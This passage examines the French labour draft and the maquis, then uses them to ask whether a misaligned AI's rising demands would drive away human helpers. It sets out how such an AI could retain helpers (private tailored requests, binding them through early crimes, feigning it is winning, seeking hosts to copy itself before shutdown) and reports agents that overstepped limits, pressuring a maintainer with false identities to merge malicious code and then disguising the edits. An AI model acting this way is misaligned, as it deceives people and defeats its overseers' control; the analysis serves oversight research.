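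The neighbour without a summons will leave home only if he gains something by it, such as the satisfaction of helping to free his own district. Suppose a camp could feed him until the end of the war and his risk of capture was 10 per cent. With eighteen months to go, he would lose 39 points by joining and 18 by staying at home, so taking part would have to be worth more than 21 points to him. With three months to go, he would lose 9 points by joining and 3 by staying at home, so it would have to be worth only more than 6. A man who wanted to fight just as much in 1943 as in 1944 might therefore have waited until the landing was near to join.

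Different numbers would move all these thresholds, but as long as hiding is harder than ordinary life, the neighbour would still stay at home when he has nothing to gain from leaving. This is the main reason to doubt that expectations of Allied victory alone could have filled the camps of March 1943.

### The dispute over the demarcation line

In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) tried to find the causes of resistance by comparing communes on either side of the line between the German-occupied zone and Vichy's. They argued that the line's exact course was arbitrary locally, so communes just north and south of it should have been alike except in who governed them. They used the same method as Stapper's study of Dutch birth dates, with distance from the line instead of month of birth.

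They concluded that resistance was significantly lower where Vichy governed. They argued that Vichy gave some French political groups a share in power, which gave those groups less reason to resist. Violent resistance was greater in areas dominated by groups that the regime excluded.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, argued that such a comparison is only as good as the historical knowledge behind it. Their main objection is that saboteurs often attacked double-track railways, and one of these ran close to the demarcation line in the Cher and the Saône-et-Loire, the two departments that account for more than 76 per cent of the sabotage in Ferwerda and Miller's study. The paper's appendix shows that, within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line, communes on the German side were on average 3.6 kilometres from the nearest double-track railway, compared with 11.7 kilometres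 on Vichy's side. The German side may therefore have had more sabotage because it had more track worth attacking.

Before D-Day, communes with a double-track railway averaged 0.69 acts of sabotage, about sixteen times as many as communes without one. Among communes that had such a railway and lay within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line, Kocher and Monteiro found an average of 0.94 on the German side and 0.79 on Vichy's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also made 50 estimates of the zone's effect on sabotage and armed attacks, controlling for railways, 45 of which were not statistically significant.

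The zones may still have made a difference. Only 27 communes within five kilometres of the line had a double-track railway, and before D-Day those on the German side averaged eight times as much sabotage as those on Vichy's. With so few communes, even a gap that large could be either real or due to chance. Ferwerda and Miller also left out communes that the line ran through, because they could not tell which side an attack there had happened on. Kocher and Monteiro calculate that this removed 106 of the 119 communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line, where the comparison should have been most reliable.

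According to Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations*, Ferwerda and Miller published a reply, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*, in 2015, a year before the final version of the critique. Kocher and Monteiro still found little effect of the zones when they repeated their analysis with Ferwerda and Miller's data, so differences in how the teams counted attacks do not explain the disagreement.

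The railway objection seriously weakens the original finding, but neither side of the debate measured the effect of the labour draft. The same French labour laws applied on both sides of the line, and German troops were present on both sides from November 1942. The other factors that Kocher and Monteiro list include votes, population, rough terrain and distance from Germany, but not the number of men called up. Sabotage is also a poor measure of evasion. A commune that hid forty evaders would score zero if no sabotage took place there, while one with no evaders could score highly if a small team from a nearby town damaged the track.

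Ferwerda and Miller's argument could still help explain why so many people obeyed the draft, since French officials enforced it. But the argument would then be about who gave the order, while both explanations of the maquis are about how people responded to it. Comparing men born a few weeks apart would be more useful, because they could live in the same village, beside the same railway.

### Where historians disagree

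Spina gives the draft the largest role. He begins with d'Aragon's remark that Laval had acted as the Resistance's supplier. D'Aragon thought that by making work in Germany compulsory, Laval brought the movement people who were lukewarm or isolated and would not have joined on their own.

Spina's claim that there would have been no maquis without the STO is convincing for the crowded camps of 1943, but not for groups such as Guingouin's and Lieutenant Geyer's. Without the draft there would probably have been some rural bands of communists, soldiers, foreigners and Jews, but they would have been much smaller, with fewer local families supporting them.

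H. R. Kedward, a British historian of the Resistance, covered the years before and after the draft in separate books. *Resistance in Vichy France* (1978) studies ideas and motivation in the southern zone from 1940 to 1942. *In Search of the Maquis* (1993), the book that Weber reviewed, is about rural resistance in the south from 1942 to 1944. Most of the people in the earlier book resisted before the draft existed, so they could not have been fleeing it. Many of them also acted when Germany seemed to be winning, so the expectation of an Allied victory does not explain their resistance either. Kedward's division is a good reason not to look for one motive that covers both the first resisters and the young men of 1943.

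In *Résistance et population (1940-1944)*, Marcot (1994) uses underground leaflets, police and prefects' reports, and diaries to study how the draft changed the wider population in Franche-Comté, a region on the Swiss border. He argues that until the end of 1942 most people regarded resistance as useless or even harmful, because it might bring more suffering for an aim that looked impossible. This changed in the first half of 1943, when the Resistance could offer practical help against the draft, which people urgently needed and could get nowhere else. The Resistance also gave them moral backing for disobeying the law, and once they saw this disobedience as justified, they saw the Resistance as justified too.

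Marcot's account helps explain why a farmer or a doctor with no son of draft age would take risks for an evader. It also allows for the influence of expectations, since an aim that had looked impossible in 1941 looked less so after Stalingrad. We cannot tell from the dates how much each change contributed, because both came in the same half-year. Local resisters wrote the leaflets to win people over, so the leaflets are good evidence of what they thought would appeal to their neighbours, but Marcot needed the police reports and diaries to find out whether it did.

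Kocher and colleagues similarly argue that French right-wing nationalists collaborated in 1940 because they expected Germany to win and saw a chance to suppress the Left. By persecuting their opponents, the collaborators then helped to create resistance. Resisters and collaborators were both nationalists, so nationalism cannot explain why some people joined the Resistance and others served Vichy.

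This supports part of each explanation. Belief in a German victory had made collaboration attractive to politicians, so growing doubt about it could well have made officials less willing to hunt evaders in 1943. Persecution pushed left-wing activists towards resistance before the labour draft did the same to much less political men. But the argument is mainly about elites and political camps, rather than people like a 21-year-old metalworker with no party, who had played no part in the choice of 1940 and still had to decide what to do about his summons.

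Historians also have better evidence about the draft than about what people expected. A summons is dated, so historians can check whether a man disappeared that week. Beliefs that Germany would lose may have formed over two years of rumours and radio broadcasts, and men often described them only after 1945, when the outcome was known. Spina points out that by December 1941 Britain and its empire, the Soviet Union and the United States were each producing more weapons than Germany. On that measure, Germany's prospects were already poor six months before Laval announced the Relève, but few people in France can have known the production figures. Some of the draft's apparent importance may therefore come from the better records it left.

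## Would an AI's rising demands drive away its human supporters?

Suppose an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended, and some people knowingly help it, perhaps by renting computers for it or arguing in public against switching it off. Over time, it asks them for more. The French labour draft may help predict whether they would leave, because the Germans also depended on people who cooperated at first and later faced heavier demands.

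The scenario is hypothetical. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI as "misaligned" if its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. According to the report, no system at the start of 2026 had the combination of abilities needed to escape human control permanently, and experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would have it.

### Who might help

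According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some people might weaken human control over AI out of malice, and others because they think humans should have less control. Users are also forming stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, and some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how common these motives are. They are also mainly reasons to instruct an AI to undermine control, rather than to join one that is already doing so.

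*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) deals with people who would help an AI without knowing it. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people for the physical work, and the user is shocked to find out.

A market for such labour already exists. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI agents can pay people to do tasks. On 20 February 2026 it listed 303 offers, 99 of which came through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the offers had attracted nearly 51,000 applications. Workers could see the task but not its purpose. The site labelled almost every poster as human, including everyone who used the software channels. Some posters probably were human, since Mehta and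 Deshkumar could not show that any AI had acted alone.

These workers have no loyalty to withdraw. Someone paid $25 to photograph a building might stop at once on learning who the customer was. No study of an AI's human helpers published in 2025 or 2026 seems to use the French draft, so the comparison is largely untested.

### Officials rather than conscripts

Most of the men who received an STO summons had never supported Germany, so their flight is evidence of how people respond to a demand from a power they already dislike. An AI's helpers would start out willing, so they would more closely resemble the gendarmes, prefects and labour inspectors who first enforced the draft and then largely stopped.

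The answer changes if an AI's supporters are compared to French officials instead of to the men who evaded labour conscription. The evaders were mostly responding to the call-ups, but few officials had to fear being summoned themselves. In 1943 the likely winner of the war changed, and it became more dangerous for officials to be known locally as zealots. If an AI's supporters behaved like these officials, they would leave when it seemed likely to lose, and heavier demands alone might not drive them away.

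One exception was Le Roy Ladurie, the agriculture minister, who resigned over the first labour conscription law while Germany still seemed to be winning. He was in no danger of being sent to a German factory, so he presumably objected to what the government was asking him to do to other people. But many of the Atlantic Wall workers left because they feared being sent to the Ruhr, and farmers turned against conscription once it applied to their own sons.

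The farmers and the Atlantic Wall workers both put up with the system while its heaviest burdens fell on other people, and withdrew when those burdens reached them. An AI that kept exempting its helpers and placed the burden on outsiders could therefore keep many of those helpers for a long time. If it broke a promise of exemption even once, the other helpers might reasonably wonder when their turn would come.

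French officials are still an imperfect match for an AI's supporters, because enforcing the law was their job and they served Vichy rather than Germany. Many could tell themselves they were protecting the country from something worse. A person who believes in an AI's aims, or loves it, may behave more like a member of Vichy's Milice. Its members could expect harsh treatment after an Allied victory, so bad news from the front could give them more reason to fight on.

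An AI could put its helpers in the same position by getting them to commit a crime early. A helper who had stolen data for it would find it much harder to go to the police, even if he regretted the theft. The first request might be small, and by the time a much larger one came, leaving would be dangerous. Developers and governments could reduce this effect by offering leniency to helpers who came forward, much as Vichy's amnesties gave some evaders a way out of the maquis.

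### What made the draft drive people away

The draft was highly visible even after French officials stopped posting workers' names in the workshops. An AI, by contrast, could send private messages from the start and ask each helper for something different. One might lend it money while another answered questions about his employer, and neither would know how much the AI was asking of the other.

Calling up whole year groups made matters worse for Vichy, because each man who refused set an example to the others. An AI that made its requests privately would have an advantage, because a hundred helpers could each be about to leave without knowing about the others. It would lose this advantage if its helpers talked to each other, as people who share an unusual cause often do.

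Removing people from home may have mattered most. Men who would not go to Germany often accepted work in a protected factory near home. An AI would rarely need to move anybody. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 91.7 per cent of the tasks on RentAHuman.ai allowed remote work. An AI's requests might therefore be much more like work in the protected factories of late 1943 than like being put on a train to Germany that March.

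An AI might also pay well. Pay alone did not get Germany as many French workers as it wanted, but those jobs were far from home and under Allied bombing. A person offered a few hours of easy work at home would need much less persuading.

Germany also needed very large numbers of workers, and Sauckel could not have met any of his quotas if 95 per cent of those called up had refused. An AI might need only a few people. If it had 1,000 supporters and needed 20 of them for some task, a harsh new demand could drive away 95 per cent and still leave 50.

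But a small secret group is vulnerable in a way that the labour draft was not. An evader who disappeared cost Germany one worker, whereas a helper who leaves an AI can report it. Suppose that each of the 20 helpers has a 5 per cent chance of going to the authorities after a new demand, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With five helpers it would be about 23 per cent. Rising demands could therefore do serious damage even if they alienated only one person. The damage would be smaller if each helper knew little about the rest of the plan, and greater if the AI depended on one person with special access, such as an engineer who could switch off a monitoring system.

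Evaders in France also needed somewhere to go, and they found it partly because the state relied on paper records and on people. Clerks could destroy records, and farmers could feed men who had no ration cards. An AI that controlled a country's registers and payments would not depend on clerks who could destroy its records, and it could notice when somebody stopped buying food or using a telephone. This would make refusal much harder, but it assumes that the AI already has the powers of a state. A helper who changed his mind long before then might only have to close an account and tell somebody what he knew.

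### Demands that rise with strength

Germany demanded more labour as its losses grew, but an AI might ask for more because it was succeeding. It might have more computers to house, or want its helpers to take over offices that had been out of reach. The helpers would then face a heavier burden just as it became clearer that they had backed the winning side.

In that case, the coercion explanation of French resistance predicts that the AI would lose helpers as its demands grow, while the expected-victory explanation predicts that it would keep them and probably attract new ones. Fear of the AI would also make refusing riskier, so even the coercion explanation does not clearly predict that many helpers would leave.

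The nearest French equivalent is June to mid-October 1942, when the demand for labour rose while German armies were still advancing. Some drafted workers disappeared or went on strike, but most of the officials enforcing the draft carried on.

This precedent is worrying but weak. It covers a few months in one country, and the officials had salaries to protect. The draft was also new, so they had not yet seen what enforcing it would involve. Some might have stopped cooperating later, even if Germany had kept winning, as more of their neighbours' sons received a summons.

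An AI's demands could also rise because it was in danger. If its developers were about to shut it down, it might urgently ask its helpers for money or for somewhere to run a copy of itself. The helpers could take this as a sign of weakness, as some people in France may have taken the labour draft. But a very strong AI might need people less and less, so its demands on them could fall, and their leaving would no longer do much to stop it.

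### Two tests of AI influence

Recent evidence shows that AI systems can pressure people and change their opinions. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests what advanced models can do, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

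In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

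The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is not evidence about loyalty, because the maintainer had never supported the agent and did not knowingly deal with an AI asking for help. The maintainer also gave up very little by refusing, and checking other people's code is part of a maintainer's work. AISI warns that there were few events and that the agents may at times have treated the exercise as fictional. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution.

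In those tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. An AI that can get help from other AI systems may depend less on human supporters, and so be less affected if they change their minds.

In the first experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had researched them in advance. The advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. When the researchers limited the AI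 to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In a later experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These results do not show that an AI could keep supporters while asking more of them. The participants were strangers to whoever was trying to persuade them, and nobody told them whether it was an AI. They risked at most a pound, and the AI did not come back with a larger request. Its influence also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus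 about four and a half months after the conversation and could no longer detect any effect on how much people donated.

An AI could talk to its supporters every day, which might stop the effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also note that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A close relative might therefore persuade a supporter whom a champion debater could not, although some supporters might trust the AI most.

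In the most troubling result, participants were almost no more likely to think that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were wrong. If supporters stay mainly because they expect their side to win, an AI might keep them by convincing them that it is winning, even if it isn't. Vichy's censors tried something similar, but people in France could listen to the BBC. An AI's supporters would also need a rival source of news that they believed.

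A better test would start with people who already use an AI and feel loyal to it. Researchers could randomly assign some to receive steadily larger requests from the AI and others to receive the same small request each week. Within each group, they could tell half that the AI was likely to stay in service and half that its developers would soon withdraw it. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of larger requests from the effect of the AI's prospects, a separation that historians of the maquis can make only roughly. But the requests would have to be harmless, so the experiment could not show who would stay loyal when helping the AI meant harming other people.
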